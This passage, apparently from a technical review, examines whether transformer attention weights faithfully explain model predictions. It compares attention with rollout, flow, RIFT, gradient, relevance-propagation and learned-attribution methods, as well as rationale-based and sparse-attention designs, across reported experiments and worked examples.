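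When a word is removed from the input, a transformer also recomputes its attention weights. To separate this effect from the loss of the word's content, Huang and Chan ran the texts with words removed through the two smaller models while keeping the attention weights frozen at their original values. Several gradient-based methods then beat attention by small margins. Huang and Chan conclude that some heavily attended words have little effect on the output, as one would expect if those words have short value vectors.

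### Tests where the source is known

Erasure tests have no correct explanation to check against. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) creates one by giving models passages that contradict what they learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model then answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight that word in the passage.

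The researchers tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used the last-layer head that best matched the answer as the attention explanation. They scored each explanation method by averaging 1 divided by the answer's position in the ranking, so a score of 1 means the answer always came first. When the model had two passages to choose from, attention scored 0.162, compared with 0.436 for integrated gradients. Attention also gave little indication of which passage the model had used, or whether it had used one at all.

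Yet attention did well on the usual faithfulness measures in the same study. The failed explanations suggest a possible reason, as they often highlighted punctuation, words like "The", or the question itself. Removing "Who" from a question can easily change the answer, so an explanation that highlights it may do well in an erasure test without showing where the answer came from.

The best method in the study, MechLight, scored 0.526. It also displays the attention weights of a single head, which it chooses by searching every layer for the head that most favours the chosen answer over a rival one. The weights of some heads can therefore be informative even when those in the last layer are not. But MechLight requires a rival answer, which is easy to supply in these tests and often impossible to supply in ordinary use. All the methods became less accurate with longer passages.

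*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten attribution methods on four models, using texts that joined an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. Attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers, was the worst method at crediting the science passage in all four models. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the published scores go up to 5.1, although the paper's definition limits them to 1.

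### Changing the attention directly

If attention weights measure influence, increasing them should have an effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this with function words, which they defined as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. Some researchers think these words help a model carry information across a sentence. Dangal and Shakya added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every function word, in all layers and heads, before the softmax. With $\delta = 2$, average attention to function words rose by 16 to 24%. The models' performance hardly improved:

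| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the extra attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 10 | No significant change |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant change |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Function words mattered in at least one of these models, OPT-1.3B, where replacing prepositions usually did more damage than replacing the same number of content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their hidden states, not through how much attention they receive.

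This is a reasonable reading, but the experiment can't establish it. If the later tokens had already received everything useful from a preposition, extra attention to it would add nothing, even if the original attention was essential. Attention also rose by only 24%, which is modest given that adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus. Dangal and Shakya measured this rise only for words five tokens away. They acknowledge that an attention sink could have absorbed the change at 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of benefit matters most to their argument. All the models are small, and the evidence of harm to LLaMA-3B comes from two seeds.

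They also argue that how much attention a model loses over distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts. In their strongest comparison, however, the model that lost more attention also did worse at retrieval. Between 5 and 80 tokens, attention fell by 90% in LLaMA-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B, and at 80 tokens LLaMA-1B picked out the right name 58.5% of the time, compared with 84% for OPT-1.3B.

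Removing attention is a more direct test of whether a model depends on it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Certain heads attended most to sentences that made plans, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work, and very little to sentences that carried out calculations. Since these weights don't measure causal effects, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how the later sentences changed. They compared the results with a second test, in which the model wrote a replacement sentence and continued from there.

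### Attention to images

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and their attention maps are tempting explanations because they look like a record of where the model looked. *AnswerMap* (2026) tested such maps on questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. The researchers greyed out the eighth of the image with the highest scores and asked again:

| Region removed | Answers changed, questions about text in images (TextVQA) | Answers changed, general questions (GQA) |
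|---|---|---|
| Most attended, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Chosen by greying out one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Chosen by AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |

AnswerMap shows the model one strip of the image at a time and prompts it to say whether the strip contains what the question is about. On TextVQA, attention was better than chance but far behind the other two methods. On GQA, removing the most attended region did no more damage than removing a random one. Redundancy in the images can't fully explain this, because the other methods found regions that mattered much more.

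*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a very different result for a model with a component trained to find relevant parts of an image. Masking the regions this component attended to reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. Attention can therefore identify regions that a model's accuracy depends on, at least when the model is trained to find them.

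In an ordinary model, the result depends on which heads the researchers examine. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention they sent to the relevant part of an image. They measured this attention from the words of the question, the last token of the prompt, or the answer. Changing only this choice typically replaced about half of the top 100 heads.

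The choice also determined whether the selected heads were ones the model needed. The researchers blocked each group of 100 heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. It fell by about 0.12 for heads chosen from the words of requests such as "Find the truck". For every group chosen from the last token, it fell no more than it did for random heads from the same layers, although the attention maps of these groups also highlighted the right region.

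Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether forcing heads to attend to a particular region would steer the answer. The chosen heads steered it no better than random ones. Results for single random groups ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a study that compared against only one could have reached almost any conclusion. Kadir and Sonntag recommend comparing against many random groups, matched by layer.

An attention map can also highlight the right region when the model's answer is wrong. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether it answered correctly. Masking the top 30% of image patches still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so the models were using information from those patches. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports on models that attend to the correct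 region but describe it wrongly. In such cases the attention map may accurately show where the model got its information, but it will mislead a user who takes it as a sign that the answer is reliable.

### When a rough signal is enough

Some uses of attention don't require a faithful explanation because developers can measure the benefit directly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attend to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. Highlighting the attended regions in the image improved their answers without further training. The method can be worthwhile even if some highlights are wrong, as long as accuracy rises overall.

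Saving memory is a similar case. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with the text. Methods such as H2O and SnapKV discard tokens that have received little attention. Dangal and Shakya warn that this could remove tokens whose hidden states still matter. The warning is fair, since answering a later question may require a token that received little attention earlier. But low attention is better evidence here that a token is unimportant than high attention is that it matters. If every head gives a token a weight near zero, removing it barely changes the heads' weighted sums, unless its value vector is unusually long. Developers can also compare the model's answers before and after discarding tokens.

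A radiologist who wants to know which part of a scan led to a generated report has no such check, and neither does a lawyer who needs to know which of two contracts an answer came from. Last-layer attention did poorly on the lawyer's kind of question in Sun and colleagues' tests. Both users need an explanation that is right about the individual case, which a good benchmark average doesn't guarantee. The benchmark result may not even hold for a different prompt. When Basu and Chakraborty shortened the instructions to GPT-2 on the short film reviews, attention's win rate fell from 73% to 43%.

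## Can attention weights be combined with other quantities into a faithful attribution?

The weights in a late layer show which positions a token reads from, but by then each position holds a mixture of information from several words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace this information back to single words by following the weights through the earlier layers.

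### Rollout and flow

Attention rollout treats each weight as the share of information that one position takes from another. It averages the heads in each layer into a single table $A_l$. The residual stream also carries every position's own vector past the attention step, and rollout counts this as half of the result:

$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I), \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$$

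The identity matrix $I$ has a 1 in each entry that links a position to itself and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the tables sums over all routes from an input token to a final position, where each route contributes the product of its weights.

Suppose a two-layer model reads "not good" followed by a full stop, and judges the sentiment from the position of the full stop. In these invented tables, the rows are the reading positions and the columns are the positions they read, both in the order of the text:

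$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \quad \hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.4 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 1, "good" attends mostly to "not", and in layer 2 the full stop attends mostly to "good". The rollout score of "not" at the full stop is 0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.05, or about 0.24.

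Attention flow treats the numbers in $\hat{A}_1$ and $\hat{A}_2$ as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow from it to the final position if no other token used the pipes. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. From "not", 0.05 can flow through its own position, 0.4 through "good" and 0.05 through the full stop, so its score is 0.50.

| Score at the full stop | "not" | "good" | Full stop |
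|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Flow | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A heatmap of layer 2 would make "good" look eight times as important as "not", while rollout and flow give the two words nearly equal scores.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, raw attention correlated at 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still mostly represents its own word, reached 0.69. On a larger model that judged film reviews, no method had a correlation above 0.14 with input gradients.

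Both methods still leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. They also give the residual stream a fixed share of one half, although its real share varies between positions and layers.

### Attention flow and Shapley values

In game theory, the Shapley value divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Each player's share is the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every possible order of adding the players one at a time. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, treated the tokens in one layer as players and the total attention flow as the payoff. They ran the flow algorithm once on the whole network and argued that the amount leaving each token is its Shapley value. They also argued that raw attention weights, rollout and leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values, except in trivial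 cases.

Shapley values have attractive guarantees. For example, a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and two players who always add the same amount get equal scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommended showing attention flow alongside more traditional explanations.

Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that this is false, because tokens can compete for the same pipes further along. In the example above, "not" and "good" share the pipe of capacity 0.4 that leads from "good" to the full stop. The largest total flow is 1, but the share of "not" can be anything from 0.05 to 0.50, depending on which solution the algorithm returns. If we recalculate the flow each time a token joins, the Shapley value of "not" is 0.275.

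Metzger and colleagues repaired the result by calculating a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. The resulting proof is trivial, as they say, because any list of scores becomes a list of Shapley values if a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. This is true even of raw attention weights, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky excluded only by assuming a payoff in which a removed token's attention passes to the others.

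A bigger limitation is that the payoff is an amount of attention rather than the model's prediction, so the guarantees don't cover how the prediction would change without a token. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) calculate Shapley values from attention and gradients in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. They acknowledge that such values are faithful to the model only to the extent that the substitute payoff is.

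### The path of least resistance

Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would favour early tokens in models that process text from left to right. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) found that attention flow ranked tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts for Qwen3 models, regardless of the tokens' meaning.

In these models, information can move only to the same position or a later one, so in the last layer a token's information can reach the answer only from that token's position or the positions after it. An early token can therefore use almost all the connections into the answer, while a late token can use only a few. If the layers below have enough parallel routes to fill those connections, a token's flow depends only on its position. Rollout has a similar bias because it adds up all the routes. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 routes to the answer position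 from the token just before it, and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions before the answer.

Jin and colleagues proposed scoring only the best single route. They treat each entry $c$ of $\hat{A}_l$ as the conductance of a wire, so its resistance is $1/c$. The resistance of a route is the sum over its wires, and a token's score is

$$\text{RIFT} = \frac{1}{\min_{\text{routes}} \sum_l 1/c_l}$$

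In the example, the best route from "not" runs through "good" and has a resistance of 1/0.4 + 1/0.4 = 5, so the score for "not" is 0.20. For "good", the resistance is 1/0.6 + 1/0.4, or about 4.2, and the score is 0.24. A connection of 0.01 would add 100 to the resistance, so a route with even one very weak connection is almost never the best.

To test whether the scores predict real effects, the researchers chose 12 tokens in each of 576 prompts and replaced each token twice with a random token of the same kind. They measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed, and compared the rankings within each prompt. Most prompts asked the model to look up a letter in a list of records such as "river: M", and the others were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The table gives average rank correlations:

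| Task | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Follow a chain of two records | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Give the first of two conflicting values | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Replacement effects are noisy, since the effects of two random replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT predicted the effect of one replacement 77 to 96% as well as the other replacement did. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT took about 1.3 milliseconds per prompt, while replacing every token took 4.4 seconds with one model and 11.4 with another. Attention flow took about 73 seconds, longer than replacing every token, which it is supposed to approximate.

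This is strong evidence that attention weights contain information about influence, but a much simpler score captures most of it. That score is the largest weight that the answer position gave a token in any layer, after averaging over heads. Its correlations were only 0.03 to 0.20 lower than RIFT's, in line with the finding that the best route from the token that held the answer was nearly always a single jump to the answer position. RIFT was also better at finding the relevant record than at ranking the other tokens, for which its correlation with the measured effects in the lookup tasks was 0.19 to 0.33.

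Like raw attention weights, the scores have no sign. Jin and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion parameters on prompts of up to 307 tokens with single-token answers. They did not test Metzger and colleagues' corrected version of attention flow, which divides each token's flow by a factor that depends on its position.

### Multiplying attention by gradients

Rollout, flow and RIFT give the same map for every class because they use only the attention weights. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of one class's logit $f$ makes the map specific to that class.

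For the earlier one-layer classifier that read "film", "charming" and "dull", these products are exactly the words' contributions to the logit, because the gradient for each weight is the word's own score. Barkan and colleagues' Grad-SAM, as Eggen and colleagues describe it, applies the idea to all $H$ heads in all $L$ layers of a transformer and keeps only positive gradients:

$$M = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h} A_{lh} \odot \max\!\left(0, \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{lh}}\right)$$

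The map for a favourable review would omit "dull", whose contribution is negative, and the map for an unfavourable review would show only "dull". In a deep network the product is only an approximation, but it had far fewer sign errors than raw attention in Liu, Li and colleagues' test.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined gradients with relevance propagation, which starts with the score of one class and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, in proportion to what they contributed. Their method has three steps:

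1. Calculate the relevance and the gradient of every attention weight for the chosen class.
2. Multiply the two, keep the positive values, average them over the heads and add the identity matrix.
3. Multiply the resulting tables across layers, as in rollout.

They tested the method on an image transformer by masking a growing share of each photograph, starting with either the most or the least relevant pixels, and averaging the model's accuracy:

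| Explanation | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 24.0% | 45.6% |
| Rollout | 20.1% | 53.1% |
| Chefer and colleagues, last layer only | 18.0% | 52.4% |
| Chefer and colleagues, without gradients | 18.2% | 52.9% |
| Chefer and colleagues, full method | 17.0% | 54.2% |

Chefer and colleagues' method beats rollout by only 3 points on one test and 1 point on the other, although they describe the advantage as large. Its ability to explain a particular class is the more useful improvement. In photographs with two objects, it highlighted a different object for each class, which rollout cannot do.

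### Relevance propagation through attention

Relevance propagation can also run all the way to the input without rollout. *AttnLRP*, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of relevance propagation for transformers did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward networks. AttnLRP takes little compute for a method that covers the whole network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes it as multiplying the input by a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass.

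Attention is the difficult part because each term in a head's weighted sum is the product of an attention weight and a value vector. AttnLRP assigns half of the term's relevance to the weight and half to the vector. The weight's half passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a word can receive relevance for directing attention to another word as well as for supplying content.

Under this equal split, the attributions can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network calculates (2 × 3) × 4, the rule gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it calculates 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Yet the two networks always produce the same output, and setting any input to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0 in both.

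You et al. also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older method that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. On BERT models that classified film reviews, CP-LRP agreed more closely with leave-one-out, especially when they applied it to the middle and later layers. AttnLRP did better on tests that add or remove many words in order of importance. Since leave-one-out underrates words that repeat the same evidence, neither result settles which method is more faithful.

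### Learning which heads to use

Some heads copy information that the answer depends on, while others mostly attend to sinks, so a plain average mixes useful and useless weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, proposed learning one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head. Their method, AT2, scores a part $s$ of the prompt by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

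where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the generated text gives to $s$ in that head. To learn the coefficients, they removed random halves of the context by blocking all attention to them and recorded how the probability of the model's response changed. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these changes.

In one example, a model used a report of an American football game to answer a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 highlighted tokens related to the answer, and so did a standard method that runs 256 removals on that one response.

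Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which took about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one run. In tests on summaries, answers to questions and the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model, AT2 was about as accurate as methods that need at least 32 runs for every response. It also did well on a model for which average attention was very inaccurate. Compared with a method that uses 32 runs per response, AT2 saves computation only after about 2,000 explanations. However, coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as those trained for the particular task, so a developer may need to train them only once per model.

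Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended this approach to models that reason about images. Their method, vStream, divides an image into regions and predicts how much removing each region would affect a step of the model's reasoning. These are the average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

| Method | Correlation with measured effects | Seconds per ten generated tokens |
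|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 0.02 |

vStream matched AttnLRP at about a hundredth of the cost, after 4.5 hours of training on one graphics processor. The correlations themselves may be inflated, since random scores should average close to zero rather than 0.31. The comparison also favours vStream, because its training used the same kind of removal as the test.

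Unlike AT2, vStream depended on suitable training examples. Versions trained on one kind of task had correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 on that task but only 0.53 to 0.65 on others. Training on a mixture of tasks solved this problem for the five kinds of task that Kang and colleagues tested.

What such a method learns depends on its training target. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network to predict, from BERT's attention weights, which words annotators would mark as justifying a label. The network's explanations matched human judgement better than those of 13 other methods on all three tasks. For two of the tasks, another language model had written the training annotations. Training on annotations makes the explanations more plausible, but it doesn't reward the network for finding the words that BERT used.

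### Is there still a reason to use attention?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argued that researchers should stop using attention to find out which input words mattered. Gradients, relevance propagation and erasure were designed to answer that question, and they usually take into account the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight describes only one step of it. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers often judged attention by how well it agreed with gradients, which they could have used in the first place.

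They anticipate the objection that attention takes little compute to obtain. A gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, which they consider extremely efficient. Their argument concerns developers who need faithful explanations. They accept that attention may suit other users and that its role in a network is worth studying.

This case is convincing against raw attention maps but weaker against methods such as AT2 and RIFT, because researchers have compared their scores with the effects of removing or replacing text. If a score predicts those effects, it doesn't matter that the quantities it combines would be misleading on their own. Gradients have not always done better on such tests. In Jin and colleagues' lookup tasks, multiplying the input by its gradient gave correlations of only 0.18 to 0.33. The argument about compute has also become stronger since 2020, because a model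 that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning may need a separate explanation for every step.

Gradient methods have improved too. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use a single backward pass to trace changes in the whole distribution of possible next words or in the model's confidence. Their methods beat established gradient-based ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and cite a study in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A developer who replaces attention with a gradient method therefore still has to choose one and test it.

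Speed hardly matters when explaining a single important answer. A lawyer who wants to know which of two contracts an answer came from can remove each in turn and run the model again.

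## Can attention be designed so that its weights do explain the output?

Researchers have also tried to build models whose attention weights don't need correcting afterwards. Some designs choose words before the network can mix information between them. Others keep the hidden states but change how the network computes or weighs them.

### Choosing words before predicting

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector processes the whole text and picks out the words to keep. A predictor then receives only those words, called the rationale. For a beer review that gave five stars for appearance, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

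The training data contained ratings but no marked words. If $z_t$ is 1 when the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 otherwise, training minimises the expected value of

$$\|\hat{y}(z) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the error in the predicted ratings. The second penalises every kept word, and the third penalises every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

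Annotators had marked which sentences in 994 reviews discussed each aspect of the beer. Lei and colleagues measured how many of the selected words fell in the right sentences, with each method selecting about the same number of words:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Linear classifier on word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |

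These figures measure plausibility, because they compare the rationales with human annotations. The argument for faithfulness is that the predictor receives only the selected words, so changing an unselected word while keeping the selection fixed cannot change the prediction. Changing a word that only has a small attention weight may still change the prediction.

However, the selector takes every word as input, and nothing explains its choices. If we change an unselected word and rerun the whole model, the selector may choose different words and so change the prediction.

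The selector could even encode the answer in its choice of words. Suppose it keeps only "is" from reviews it classifies as unfavourable, such as "The film is charming but dull", and only "the" from those it classifies as favourable. The predictor can then learn that "is" means unfavourable. The rationale would correctly show what the predictor received, but not why the model classified the review as unfavourable. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck.

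The training loss does not rule out such a code, because keeping one word adds very little to the loss and a correct prediction lowers it for both networks. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes this kind of cooperative training as the usual approach. The beer results suggest that the selector mostly chose relevant words, although a code could also use words from the right sentences.

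In *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier methods for linking the rationale to the label but neglecting its relationship to the full text. They trained their model so that rationales and full texts had similar distributions of internal features and outputs. This should make it harder for the model to encode the label in an arbitrary word, because a lone "is" has little in common with a whole review.

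### Training the predictor separately

Joint training is also difficult in practice. Keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice, so Lei and colleagues had to estimate the selector's gradient from random samples. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found this approach unstable and sensitive to its settings. Their alternative, FRESH, has three steps:

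1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts, then use its attention weights or gradients to score each word.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the passage with the highest total score. For short film reviews, this was 20% of the text.
3. Train a new classifier that receives only the kept words.

The scores in the first step don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the second classifier receives only the kept words. FRESH therefore uses attention to choose the input rather than to explain a prediction. The second classifier is also trained on fragments, which are often unlike the training data of a model in an erasure test. Jain and colleagues report that versions of FRESH predicted more accurately than jointly trained models.

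Separate training removes the pressure to develop a code, because the first classifier is not trained to improve the second one's predictions. But the second could still use accidental patterns in the selection. For example, if the first classifier attended to full stops mainly in unfavourable reviews, the second could learn to treat a kept full stop as evidence that a review is unfavourable.

The rationale also doesn't show how the second classifier combines the words. A user who sees "not", "good" and "cheap" knows which words the classifier used, but not whether it applied "not" to "good" or to "cheap".

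### Sparse attention weights

Unlike softmax, sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, can produce weights of exactly zero. It takes the scores $e$ and finds the closest set of non-negative weights that sum to one:

$$\text{sparsemax}(e) = \arg\min_{p}\|p - e\|^2, \qquad p_i = \max(e_i - \tau, 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. If the words "a dull film" have scores of 0, 2 and 1.5, softmax gives them weights of about 0.08, 0.57 and 0.35. Sparsemax, with $\tau = 1.25$, gives them weights of 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

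The resulting heatmap is easier to read because it highlights fewer words. But the zero weight applies to the hidden state at the position of "a", and information from that word may still reach the output through the other two states.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether sparsity helps in recurrent networks and small transformers. They measured how well the attention ranking agreed with gradient rankings of the hidden states, and separately with gradient rankings of the input words. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, first for softmax and then for sparsemax:

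| Model and task | Agreement on hidden states | Agreement on words |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.36 → 0.31 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.80 → 0.97 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.72 → 0.67 |

Sparse attention usually identified the important hidden states better. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a state with zero weight adds nothing to the sum and normally has zero gradient. But agreement on which words were important fell in four of the six cases and rose clearly in only one.

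Meister and colleagues also measured how widely each hidden state's sensitivity was spread over the input words, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). In the BiLSTM on IMDB, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax, so a short list of hidden states doesn't lead to a short list of words.

Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may even lead a network to spread information across its states, and on IMDB the agreement on words tended to fall as they made attention sparser. The BiLSTM's result on SST doesn't fit this pattern, and they cite a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity made explanations more useful. It therefore seems safer to conclude that sparse weights don't reliably improve the link to words.

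### Making the hidden states differ

Attention weights have little effect on the output when the vectors they multiply are nearly the same. Suppose two hidden states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the weighted sum (1, 0.08), and swapping them gives (1, −0.08), so a classifier will probably make the same prediction. If the states were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap would change the sum from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

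Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the similarity between hidden states by averaging the cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in a text. A value of 1 means all the states point in the same direction. In ordinary LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, the average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

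They tried two ways of making the states differ. The diversity LSTM adds the similarity to the training loss, so the network has to balance accurate predictions against varied states. The orthogonal LSTM changes the calculation itself. It removes from each new state $\hat{h}_t$ the part that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier states, $\bar{h}_t$:

$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot \bar{h}_t}{\bar{h}_t \cdot \bar{h}_t}\,\bar{h}_t$$

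On IMDB, the similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 with the diversity penalty and to 0.18 with the orthogonal LSTM. The effect on accuracy depended on the task:

| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Diabetes | 92.3% | 92.0% | 87.1% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 78.2% | 77.0% | 76.5% |
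| bAbI questions that need two facts | 40.1% | 40.2% | 56.1% |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.1% | 58.2% | 54.3% |

Mohankumar and colleagues then repeated two earlier experiments. When they erased hidden states in descending order of attention weight, as Serrano and Smith had, the two new models' predictions changed after far fewer erasures than the ordinary LSTM's on several datasets. Paraphrase detection was an exception, perhaps because the task requires the whole sentence. In question answering, the ordinary LSTM's predictions already changed after few erasures, because it attended to the answer word itself.

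Shuffling the attention weights, a test Jain and Wallace had used, substantially changed the new models' output, but on several datasets it barely changed the ordinary LSTM's output.

These results show that the weights now matter to the output, but both tests alter hidden states or weights rather than words. Two states can point in different directions and still contain information about other words. In principle, a network could store the meaning of "dull" at the position of "film" while keeping every state distinct.

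Other evidence suggests that the link between attention weights and input words also improved. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a selector like Lei and colleagues' to find a short set of words that preserved each model's predictions. On IMDB, the ordinary LSTM gave these words 47% of its attention, while the diversity LSTM gave them 76%. The correlation between attention and input gradients rose on 13 of the 14 tasks, for example from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

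The heatmaps also became more plausible. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%, and annotators preferred the diversity LSTM's map in 72.3% of cases.

### Tying hidden states to words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to keep each hidden state close to its own word. Classification doesn't require a network to preserve individual words, so they added training objectives that encourage it. One penalises the squared distance between each hidden state and its word's embedding. Another hides some words and trains the network to predict them.

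When the final classifier was run on one hidden state at a time in an ordinary network, even the states of neutral words often gave nearly the same prediction as the whole text. On AG News, the average confidence from a single state was 0.89 in the ordinary network and 0.62 in the network with the distance penalty.

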